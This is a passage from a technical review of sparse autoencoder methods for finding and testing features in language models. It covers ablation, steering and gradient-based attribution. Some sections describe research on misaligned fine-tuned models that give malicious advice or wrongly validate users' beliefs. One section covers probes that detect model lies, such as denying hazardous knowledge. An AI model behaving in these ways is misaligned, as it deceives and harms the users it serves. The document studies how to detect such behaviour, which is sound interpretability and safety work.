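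*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger ablation study on features for single words. These are the easiest features to check, because ablating a feature for "river" should lower the model's logit for "river". The study covered several models and kinds of SAE, and compared each feature with a random one of similar average strength. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, ablating the word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the random features did.

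But the effects were usually small. Features for ordinary nouns made up about half the sample, and ablating one lowered the noun's logit by 0.06 on average. Only 13% of these ablations changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% for number features. In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers had 13 to 30 times as much effect on the logit as ablations in the first quarter, which fits the finding that output features are mostly in later layers.

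Cho and colleagues also found signs of redundancy. With one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the word kept roughly the same rank among the tokens promoted at that layer after 96% to 98% of ablations. So even when a feature has an obvious meaning and a measurable effect, the model can often do without it.

### Directions that detect and directions that change

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a probe to compare detection with causal effect. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly about factual statements. Their probe direction $w$ separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, the alignment between the probe and each feature's decoder direction $d_i$. They also ranked the features by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. Only 12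 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Ablating 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features high only in the probe ranking and 1% for 16 random features. The features high only in the probe ranking had a larger effect on the probe's own score. On statements not used for the ranking, with 28 features per set, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

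The random features were probably a weak baseline, because Tiwari and colleagues matched them in number but not in activity. Most SAE features are inactive on any given token, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. The comparison between the other two sets is more informative. The 16 features most aligned with the probe accounted for more of the activation than the 16 features high in both rankings (13.9% of its length against 5.7%). Ablating them still changed fewer answers, so the size of the change to the activation does not explain the difference between the two sets.

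The features that changed answers evidently pushed the model toward saying "True", whether or not that was correct, so they did not control honesty either. Of 90 changed answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%.

The best set was chosen by each feature's contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both its activity and its direction. It changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). This is moderately encouraging for contrast scores, which are also based on activity. But the study covers one model, one layer and one task.

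Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, worked with whole directions instead of SAE features. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations of two sets of texts, and let $\Sigma$ describe how activations vary within each set. They compared the directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each set, which helps to tell the sets apart. When $\lambda$ is large, the result is simply the difference between the averages.

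Suppose the averages of warm and neutral replies differ by 1 in each of two dimensions, with a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 9 in the second. For $\lambda = 0$, the weights are 1 and 1/9, because the noisier dimension is less useful for classifying a reply. But turning a neutral reply into a typical warm one requires moving it equally far in both dimensions, and steering along this direction moves it nine times as far in the first as in the second.

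To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured their side effect on a set $N$ of unrelated sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. All directions were compared at the same $K$, so that none could do better just by disturbing the model more.

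Researchers tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probing directions had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between average activations. But when steering toward truthful answers, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of that difference. Across ten layers per model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference between average activations as the best probing directions were in 59 of 60 cases.

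For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference between the averages, so a good detector is sometimes a good steering direction too. Some directions between these two steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

Cohen's $d$, like the probe, penalizes spread within each set. A researcher who wants features for steering might therefore also rank them by the plain difference in average strength, multiplied by the length of the decoder direction. The candidates would still need testing, because the result for whole directions may not carry over to single features.

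### A sound test

Suppose 20 candidate features for warmth have passed the earlier checks. The researcher first needs prompts that weren't used to choose them, including some with a different wording or subject, because testing on the same prompts can overestimate the features' effect. When Munigety rephrased the prompts for GPT-2, the name features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

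Researchers should steer with each feature at several strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) ranked features by how much their frequency differed between two sets of prompts, then steered with them at strengths from 0 to 20. In one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features needed a strength above 20 to reach the target effect, but in a later layer 46% did. Testing at one strength could therefore reject many features that work at a higher one. Choosing the best of several strengths also favors results that are strong by chance, so researchers should choose the strength on half of the new prompts and measure the effect on the rest.

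Random features control for the effect of perturbing the model at all. For steering, the random push should match the candidate's in length, $|\alpha|\,\|d_i\|$, or in side effect $K$ on unrelated text. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering the three models toward "unknown" made them decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more of the questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Steering along a random direction with the same side effect added only 1 to 9 points. For ablation, the random features should be about as active as the candidates on the same replies, since removing an inactive feature does nothing.

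The number of controls limits how small the $p$-value can be. If a candidate has a larger effect than all 99 random control features, the $p$-value is 1 in 100. With 20 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold is 0.05/20, or 1 in 400, so the researcher needs at least 399 controls. They can reuse the same controls for several candidates if the steering strengths match.

Steering too strongly can make a model repeat "so sorry" until the reply ends, and a grader who looks only for sympathy may give that reply a high score. The researcher should therefore also measure fluency and report it at every steering strength. Tiwari and colleagues counted an output as coherent if it was "True" or "False". That check is enough for one-word answers but would be far too weak for chat replies, for which a separate fluency rating is better.

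Graders, whether people or a language model, should see the original, steered and control replies in random order, without being told which is which. Grading properties other than warmth is also useful. For the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, it can show whether a feature changes warmth without also changing how often the model agrees with false beliefs.

The way researchers intervene can itself affect the output. Arad and colleagues replaced each activation with the SAE's reconstruction after changing one feature, which discards the error term. Losing that term could make replies less warm or less fluent. Adding the change to the original activation keeps the error term. If researchers use the reconstruction instead, the baseline should be a run that uses the reconstruction without steering.

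To test whether warmth depends on the candidate features, the researcher ablates each one while the model writes replies that would normally be warm, then ablates them in groups. Suppose the replies stay warm after each single ablation but become neutral when five features are ablated together. If ablating five equally active random features leaves the replies warm, the warmth depends on the group. If the replies stay warm even after the group ablation, the features may still contribute, because the model may have other ways to produce warmth that the ranking did not find.

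## Ranking features by their estimated effect on the response

Steering with one feature at a time is practical for 1,000 features but not for 2 million, so researchers need a ranking to choose which ones to test. Wang and colleagues, for example, kept the 1,000 features whose activation rose the most in misaligned copies of GPT-4o. Any influential feature below the cutoff goes untested.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use estimated causal effects to rank features. Their method, attribution, estimates for all features at once how much each one raised the probability of a given response. They sample several responses to the same prompt from the same model, pick one with the behavior of interest and one without it, and compare each feature's estimated effects on the two.

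An ordinary contrast score can't rank features on prompt tokens, because the activations there are identical for both responses. The responses can still differ in how strongly they depend on those activations, and a gradient measures that dependence.

### Deriving the score

Let $L$ be the log-loss of a response $C$, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $C$. Let $x_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer. If the decoder direction $d_i$ has length 1, the projection $x_t \cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

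Mean ablation replaces this projection with $\bar{x} \cdot d_i$, its average over a large collection of prompts, and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The loss then changes by

$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(x_t\cdot d_i \leftarrow \bar{x}\cdot d_i) - L(x_t\cdot d_i)$$

If this is positive, the ablation makes the response less likely, so the feature had helped to produce it.

Computing the change exactly requires a separate run of the model for each feature. The shortcut is to calculate the gradient $g_t$, the slope of the loss with respect to the activation, which a single backward pass through the network gives for every token. The slope in the feature's direction is $g_t \cdot d_i$. Multiplying it by the distance the ablation moves the projection gives a first-order estimate:

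$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx \delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

The researchers average this over the prompt tokens, do the same for a response $C'$ without the behavior, and subtract. If $g'_t$ is the gradient for $C'$, the result is

$$\Delta\delta_i = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big((g_t-g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of prompt tokens. The activation appears once, because it is the same for both responses. Finally, they average over many pairs.

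Suppose a user asks about a headache, and the model sometimes answers carefully and sometimes maliciously. At one prompt token, four features might have these values:

| Feature | Distance from mean | Gradient, malicious | Score, malicious | Gradient, careful | Score, careful | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | +5 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Harsh tone | +1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
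| English text | +3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Careful advice | −2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The health-question feature is five times as far above its mean as the harsh-tone feature, but its score for the malicious response is only a quarter as large. Ablating the harsh-tone feature would raise the malicious response's loss by about 0.2, making the response about 18% less likely. The English-text feature has the largest effect on each response, but it raises the likelihood of both equally, so the difference between its two scores is zero.

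The last row shows that a feature can also score highly because it is unusually weak. Ablating the careful-advice feature would raise it to its average and make the malicious response less likely. A researcher who wants less malice should therefore strengthen this feature. Choosing the direction of steering requires looking at both factors.

The formula uses the projection instead of the strength $z_i$ from the SAE's encoder. A feature that the encoder sets to zero can therefore still get a score. Features with nearly the same direction also get nearly the same score, so some of the top 100 may be near-duplicates.

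Averaging signed scores also hides features whose effect changes direction between prompts. If a feature promotes malice on half the prompts and prevents it on the rest, its average may be near zero. *AtP* (2024), which uses the same approximation to estimate the importance of a model's components, averages absolute values to avoid this cancellation. This helps find anything influential, but it loses the direction of the effect.

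### What the difference estimates

Dupre la Tour and Mossing think attribution works best on responses that the model itself has sampled. There is a mathematical reason to agree. Let $P(B)$ be the probability that the model's response shows the behavior. Because $P(B)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that show it, its slope with respect to any activation satisfies

$$\nabla \log P(B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p(C)\mid C \text{ shows the behavior}\right]$$

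The same holds for responses without the behavior. With enough sampled pairs, the difference in attribution therefore estimates how much ablating the feature would lower the log-odds of the behavior, $\log\frac{P(B)}{1-P(B)}$. For example, if the behavior occurs in 20% of responses and the estimate is 0.3, ablating the feature should lower the rate to about 16%.

If the malicious responses happen to be shorter, an ordinary contrast on the response tokens will favor features related to length. In the average attribution difference, a feature for short answers scores only as far as it changes the chance of malice. This advantage depends on sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities and on using the total loss of each response, because averaging the loss over tokens would give long responses less weight. It also holds only on average, so with a few dozen pairs, accidental differences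 in wording could still lift some of 2 million features to the top. It is wise to check the ranking on pairs that weren't used to make it.

The score can't explain why one response to a prompt turned out malicious and another did not, since the prompt activations were the same for both and the difference was due to chance. It also misses features that become relevant only after the response has begun. For example, a model might start a careful answer, write one sarcastic phrase by chance and continue in that tone. A score computed on the prompt would not identify the features that kept the sarcasm going.

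### Two case studies

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of responses, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same prompt. They kept the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. Many of these features had directions close to those of words related to misbehavior, such as "outrage" for the first feature, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth.

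They then steered with each feature on the attribution list, subtracting it from the misaligned model to see whether misalignment fell and adding it to a separate, aligned model to see whether misalignment rose. GPT-5 graded the responses. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and the aligned one. The attribution list contained more features that could change the model's behavior in either direction, and the average change was larger.

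The second case study used 148 pairs and concerned a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Attribution again produced more features that worked for steering, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked first in both studies. When the researchers added it to the aligned models, misalignment increased by 53% and undesirable validation by 40% (presumably percentage points). No other feature on either list had as large an effect in these tests.

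Dupre la Tour and Mossing named one feature "provocative". The texts that activated it most were political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. Its direction promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory responses. A label based only on the activating texts would probably have mentioned politics, so someone skimming a list of labels for signs of misalignment or flattery could have missed the feature.

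Surprisingly, one feature can produce both malice and excessive agreement. Perhaps the two behaviors have a common cause in the model. But a feature for extreme rhetoric might also make any response more extreme, producing a violent suggestion in one test and emphatic agreement in the other. Steering the aligned models can't show which explanation is right. It would help to ablate the feature in each misaligned model and see whether both behaviors become less common, and to have graders score the intensity of the language separately.

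### What the OpenAI comparison leaves open

The two rankings differ in more than the use of gradients. The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two sets of responses from one model. Only the attribution ranking used information about which responses were bad, which may explain some of its advantage. A closer comparison would rank features on the same 35 pairs by how much their strength differs on the response tokens.

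Another useful baseline would be the gradient alone, without the activation factor. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient identifies the features that could most increase the probability of a response, while attribution identifies the ones that actually did, because it also requires a feature's activation to differ from its average. By this account, the gradient should work better than attribution for choosing features to steer an aligned model, which was half of their test.

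The choice of measure can change the ranking a lot. In a vision model examined in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), the feature ranked second by attribution was 146th by gradient. It had a small gradient but was very active. Rankings by activation and by gradient-weighted activation can differ just as much. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) reports that only about 18% of the top features by activation were also among the top features when the gradient was included.

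The method also needs prompts that produce both responses with the behavior and responses without it. If only 1% of responses show the behavior, 20 samples have about an 18% chance of containing an example. If the model validates a certain belief every time, there is no appropriate response to pair with the validating one. A person can write the missing response, but the gradient then partly reflects what would make the model write like that person. Using only prompts that produce both kinds of response excludes those on which the model almost always behaves the same way, so the ranking may provide little information about features that make a behavior nearly certain.

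### Comparing scores within the same models

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared attribution with other scores, with the model and prompts held fixed. They used four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, and eleven tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's language or completing a sum. The outcome was the log-probability of the answer.

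Activations alone can't show which features affect the response. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, but the rest of the model uses only the second. Any score based on activations and outputs will treat them the same, although changing the first would have no effect. The gradient distinguishes them because it is zero for the first.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first by a statistical measure of importance changed the probability to 0.353. Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd changed it to 0.403, even though this ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. Gradient-based estimates were close to both results. Guo and colleagues chose the example to illustrate that a feature can rank high statistically and have little effect on the output, so it isn't evidence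 of how often that happens.

Their wider results are also favorable. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. The researchers also used each score to choose up to ten features per task on one part of the data, and ablated the whole set on the rest. There were 28 combinations of model and task:

| Score compared with attribution | Combinations where attribution's set had the larger effect |
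|---|---|
| Correlation with the answer's log-probability | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test between high and low log-probabilities | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between average strengths | 24 of 28 |

The difference between averages is the closest of these to the contrast scores used for warm and neutral replies, and it was the strongest competitor in the table. Attribution's average advantage over it was significant before correction for the five scores that Guo and colleagues tested, but not after. Most of that advantage came from Gemma 2 9B, and Gemma 2 2B showed none on average. The researchers also designed this comparison after seeing their overall results. The evidence therefore favors attribution over simple differences, but less decisively than the first two rows might suggest.

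Attribution became less useful as the steering grew stronger. In a slightly different set of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the candidate feature with the highest attribution also had the greatest steering effect per unit of push. It did in all 28 combinations for very small pushes, in 16 when the push equaled the feature's highest recorded activation, and in only 5 at five times that size, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A researcher who plans to steer strongly still has to test a fairly long list of candidates.

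The gradient also has to come from the model's own output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from GPT-2's SAE features, then used three methods to attribute the probe's prediction to those features. The methods largely agreed, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 for the nonlinear probe. But their scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of each feature's effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and none reliably predicted the direction of that effect. This is probably because the methods explained the probe, which had learned what separates positive from negative reviews, and GPT-2 may use other features.

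### Where the linear estimate fails

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the current activation to the average. Suppose the probability of a response is $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the feature's projection and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, and suppose the projection is 6 and its average is 0. Ablation would lower the probability from 99.8% to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69. But the loss curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of −0.0025, so the estimated change is 0.015 and attribution would place the feature near the bottom of the list despite its large effect.

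Integrated gradients, the most common refinement, replaces the slope at the starting point with an average over $K$ points on the way to the baseline:

$$\delta^{\text{IG}}_{i,t} = -\big((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_t^{(k)}\cdot d_i$$

Here $g_t^{(k)}$ is the gradient at point $k$. In the example, three points at 5, 3 and 1 give 0.65, close to the true 0.69. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps for SAE features and a baseline of zero instead of the average.

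If only one feature moves along the path, the integrated gradients estimate approaches that feature's exact ablation effect as the number of points grows. But this requires several runs for every feature, which takes more compute than ablating each one. To save time, researchers can move many features together, but the slopes then also reflect changes in the other features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that several versions of integrated gradients are in use for internal activations, so results from two papers may not be comparable.

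How much the refinement helps seems to depend on the setting. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that the simple estimate was generally good for SAE features but sometimes too low, and that integrated gradients improved it significantly. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), however, the simple estimates for components of Pythia-70M were 10 to 100 times smaller than the measured effects of mean ablation. The paper explains that training brings a model close to a minimum of its loss, where slopes are small and curvature matters more. The underestimate may be smaller for the difference between two responses, because training didn't minimize that difference.

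Estimates can also be too large. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) estimated the importance of connections between model components. Their estimates were typically about twice the true effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimates were still good at picking out connections that earlier research had identified as important, so a ranking can be useful even when the individual estimates are inaccurate.

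Other methods change how the estimate passes through the network. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing an output's value among the parts that produced it. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.006 to 0.956. For circuits of SAE features, RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients and required less computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to the layers after the component being changed and adds a correction for curvature, but leaves SAE features for future work.

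In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the ranking directly. Their method repeatedly keeps a random number of the highest-scoring components, replaces the others with values from a different prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the output changes as little as possible. Because it changes many components at once, it can account for how they interact, unlike a sum of separate estimates. On a benchmark for locating important components, it significantly outperformed integrated gradients and the other methods tested. However, it needs thousands of training steps in some settings, whereas simple attribution needs one backward pass per response.

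The simple estimate can be wrong for a group of features even when it is accurate for each one. Guo and colleagues ablated ten high-attribution features together on a prompt about Italy. The separate estimates added up to a predicted increase in the probability of "Italian", but the probability fell from 0.622 to 0.593.

For warm replies, it is reasonable to use attribution only to narrow the search. A researcher could sample replies to each prompt, pair warm ones with neutral ones, and keep the few hundred features with the largest attribution differences. That is few enough to ablate each feature directly and measure how the probabilities of both replies change. Syed and colleagues took a similar approach to identifying relevant connections, and found that a quick estimate followed by exact tests on what remained worked better than the estimate alone.

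## How the result depends on the dictionary of features

A ranking can only contain features that are in the dictionary. The model may therefore treat the warm replies differently from the neutral ones even if no feature separates them. The difference may be in the error term, or the dictionary may divide it among many features that each separate the sets only weakly.

### Missing features

Some features are missing because the provider removed them. Goodfire took "toxic" features out of its public SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B before releasing it, but offers safety researchers access to them on request. According to its safety page, the company filters out features for harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviors. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from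 this SAE and about 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, which are never active, so the number of harmful features removed is unknown.

Suppose a researcher used the public SAE to compare Llama 3.3 70B with a copy trained on bad advice. The filter may well have removed any counterpart of the toxic persona feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. The ranking would then list only other features that had changed, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that no such persona was involved.

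Other gaps are accidental. Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so a concept that rarely comes up there may have no feature. An SAE can also lose a property that takes many different forms, as the theorem from Ma and colleagues suggests.

A researcher can check for gaps by measuring how much of the difference between the sets is in the error term:

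$$m = \frac{\|\bar{\varepsilon}^{+}-\bar{\varepsilon}^{-}\|}{\|\bar{x}^{+}-\bar{x}^{-}\|}$$

If $m$ is close to 1, the features account for little of the difference between the average activations. Another useful check is to train a probe on the full activations. If the probe separates held-out warm and neutral replies well but no single feature does, the model represents a difference that the ranking does not capture.

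The share of variance an SAE explains is a poor substitute for these checks. In some models, nearly all the variation in the activations lies along one direction, because a few dimensions take very large values on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

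### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also represent a property in pieces. In feature splitting, one dictionary has a general feature where another has several narrow ones. Suppose a feature for sympathy is active in 40% of 1,000 warm replies and 10% of 1,000 neutral ones. A larger dictionary might instead have separate features for sympathy about illness, about work and so on. If the pieces are equally common and each reply activates at most one, the scores are:

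| Feature | Warm | Neutral | Difference | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sympathy | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 15.5 |
| One of four pieces | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 points | 6.9 |
| One of ten pieces | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 4.3 |

The replies are the same in every row, but with ten pieces, none reaches the $z$ of about 5 needed when testing 65,536 features.

Absorption can stop a general feature from activating on some of the examples it should cover. Suppose the dictionary has features for both sympathy and condolences. Every condolence is sympathetic, so the SAE can represent one with a single active feature instead of two by adding the sympathy direction to the condolence feature and leaving the sympathy feature off. Suppose also that condolences account for 25 of the 40 percentage points in the warm set and 1 of the 10 in the neutral set, and that no reply has more than one sympathetic sentence.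 The sympathy feature is then active in 15% of warm replies and 9% of neutral ones. Its difference falls from 30 points to 6, and its $z$ falls to about 4.1. The condolence feature has a difference of 24 points, so the researcher might conclude that the warm replies differ mainly in offering condolences.

The researcher can reduce both problems by grouping related features and counting a reply if any feature in the group is active. In these examples, this restores the original 40% and 10%. The researcher should group features by their directions or labels, without looking at which set each feature favors, because otherwise chance differences would add up.

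It is not obvious which features count as related, however. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity of direction, of activity and of effect on the output. They measure the similarity in activity between feature $j$ of one SAE and feature $k$ of another by

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

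which is 1 if their strengths are always proportional and 0 if they are never active together. In their idealized model of splitting, all the pieces have the same direction as the general feature. But with ten equal pieces, the similarity in activity between each piece and the general feature is only $\sqrt{1/10}$, or about 0.32, and between two pieces it is zero. The reverse can also happen, with two features always active together but pointing in unrelated directions. Contrast scores depend only on strengths, so activity is the more relevant measure for checking whether two dictionaries give the same result.

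To compare whole dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its average squared strength, and then distribute one dictionary's weights over the other's features in the way that best matches features with similar activity. When a feature in one dictionary is split into several in the other, this method divides its weight among the pieces, whereas a search for the single best match would find only one of them.

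### Training the dictionary again

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so two SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites an earlier study of Llama 3 8B in which two such SAEs shared only about 30% of their features.

The paper counts a feature as recurring if a decoder direction in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, the features that matter most to the model recurred less often than random ones. About 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

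The dominant direction causes this because an SAE that keeps a fixed number of features per token can reconstruct it from many different combinations of features, and the combination differs between training runs. The features in these combinations have large ablation effects, so they fill the top of the ranking. The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction from the activations before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards.

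The same thing happens in crosscoders, the dictionaries trained on two sets of activations at once. With three seeds per condition in Pythia-1.4B, these shares of features recurred:

| Activations compared | Top 50, standard | Top 50, direction removed | All features, standard | All features, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 91.3% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| An earlier training snapshot and the final model | 2.7% | 93.0% | 69.7% | 66.4% |

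The top 50 features here are ranked by how much they contributed to the reconstruction, not by contrast score. Features that rebuild the dominant direction can reach the top of a contrast ranking only if their strengths differ between the two sets. In Llama 3.1 8B, these features are active almost only on the special token that begins every text, so leaving out that token should prevent most of the problem. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction still dominates without the first token. In that case, a researcher can drop every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which removed at most 4% of active features in the models tested.

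The last two columns are more worrying for contrastive feature discovery, because about a third of all features did not recur even after the fix. A feature at the top of the warm and neutral ranking may therefore exist only in that dictionary. A researcher with a second SAE can repeat the ranking and look for a feature, or group of features, with similar activity on the same replies. Groups may well be more stable, since the paper also cites evidence that sets of features from different runs largely span the same space even when the individual features differ.

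### Topics and longer passages

Some kinds of property may be easier to find than others. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from a model in which a text's embedding $D$ is the sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one of the text's topics, plus noise. Let the columns of $W$ be the topic directions and $a$ the strengths of the topics. Under their assumptions, including that topics contribute independently, the most probable strengths are those that minimize

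$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D-Wa\|^2 + \beta\sum_k a_k, \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\beta$ comes from the assumed distribution of strengths. This is the SAE's loss, with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes in the data, better suited to exploring a collection of texts than to steering a model.

If they are right, topical features should be the easiest to find by contrast. A subject such as cancer treatment usually runs through a whole reply, so many tokens add to the feature's pooled strength, while sympathy may appear in one sentence. Matching the sets on topic is therefore more important. However, a "topic" in this mathematical sense is anything that adds a fixed direction to the embedding, so a tone or a layout could qualify too. The steering results with the toxic persona feature show that at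 least some features do more than describe a theme.

Another way to find properties that extend over many tokens is to train the SAE on longer passages. Wang and colleagues trained passage-level SAEs that could detect backtracking without its usual words. They also examined 1,000 random features from each of their dictionaries. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. In the SAE trained to reconstruct a passage's average activation, 34.8% of the features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary token-level SAE.

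A second design predicts the average activation of the neighboring passage. When it was tested on matching passages from the same document that shared few words, the correct match ranked in the top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the best token-level SAE. But neighboring passages usually share a subject, so this design may favor topics even more, and the first design seems better for warmth.

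Passage-level features have disadvantages for studying chatbots. They don't show which token made a passage stand out. Wang and colleagues also trained them on passages that the model read without the preceding text, but the meaning of a chatbot's reply often depends on the user's message. They tested only one language model, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to others.

### Comparing features with the full activations

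An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They could still make a property easier for a simple classifier to detect. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this with lies. They trained probes for Gemma 2 27B on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either the activations at layer 31 or the 131,072 SAE features at the same layer. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The AUCs for the simplest probe, logistic regression, were:

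| Kind of lie | Activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting itself, for example as human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The SAE features had no clear advantage with this probe or the more complex ones. However, most scores were near or below chance, so neither kind of probe generalized much to the new lies. The researchers ran no significance tests and used only one layer for this comparison. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about SAEs, and perhaps stronger evidence that changing the kind of lie matters more than choosing between features and activations.

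For detection alone, a probe on the activations is simpler and needs no dictionary.

### Scoring dictionaries with pairs of stories

A benchmark can help a researcher choose among several dictionaries for the same model. For the benchmark *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair about computers, the first story describes an immensely powerful machine, and the second describes a useless device in a dusty corner.

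For each pair, they average every feature's strength over the tokens of each story, which gives the vectors $V_1$ and $V_2$. Leaving aside some rescaling, the SAE's two scores are

$$C = \max_i |V_1 - V_2|_i, \qquad I = \max_i |V_1 + V_2 - I_{\text{avg}}|_i$$

where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the pairs. $C$ is high if some feature distinguishes the two stories, and $I$ is high if some feature is unusually active or inactive for that subject. The final score is $C + I - 0.25\,S$, where $S$ measures sparsity.

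Gulko and colleagues compared their ranking of 48 SAEs with the interpretability scores from SAEBench, an established benchmark that uses language models as judges. The rank correlation was 0.71, or 0.55 without the sparsity term. They chose the weight of 0.25 using the same 48 SAEs, so the 0.71 is probably somewhat too high.

CE-Bench takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't check what the highest-scoring feature represents. In the computer example, a feature for dusty rooms could give the SAE a high score. The researcher could instead test each dictionary on a known difference similar to the one being studied, as Jiang and colleagues did with rewritten tones, and check whether the relevant features rank highest.

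### Wrong labels

Some labels do not indicate what a feature responds to. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, labels one feature in Goodfire's public SAE "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres". The terms refer to a fashion brand, a set of teeth (in German), electric bikes and trees (in French). Another feature in the same SAE has no label.

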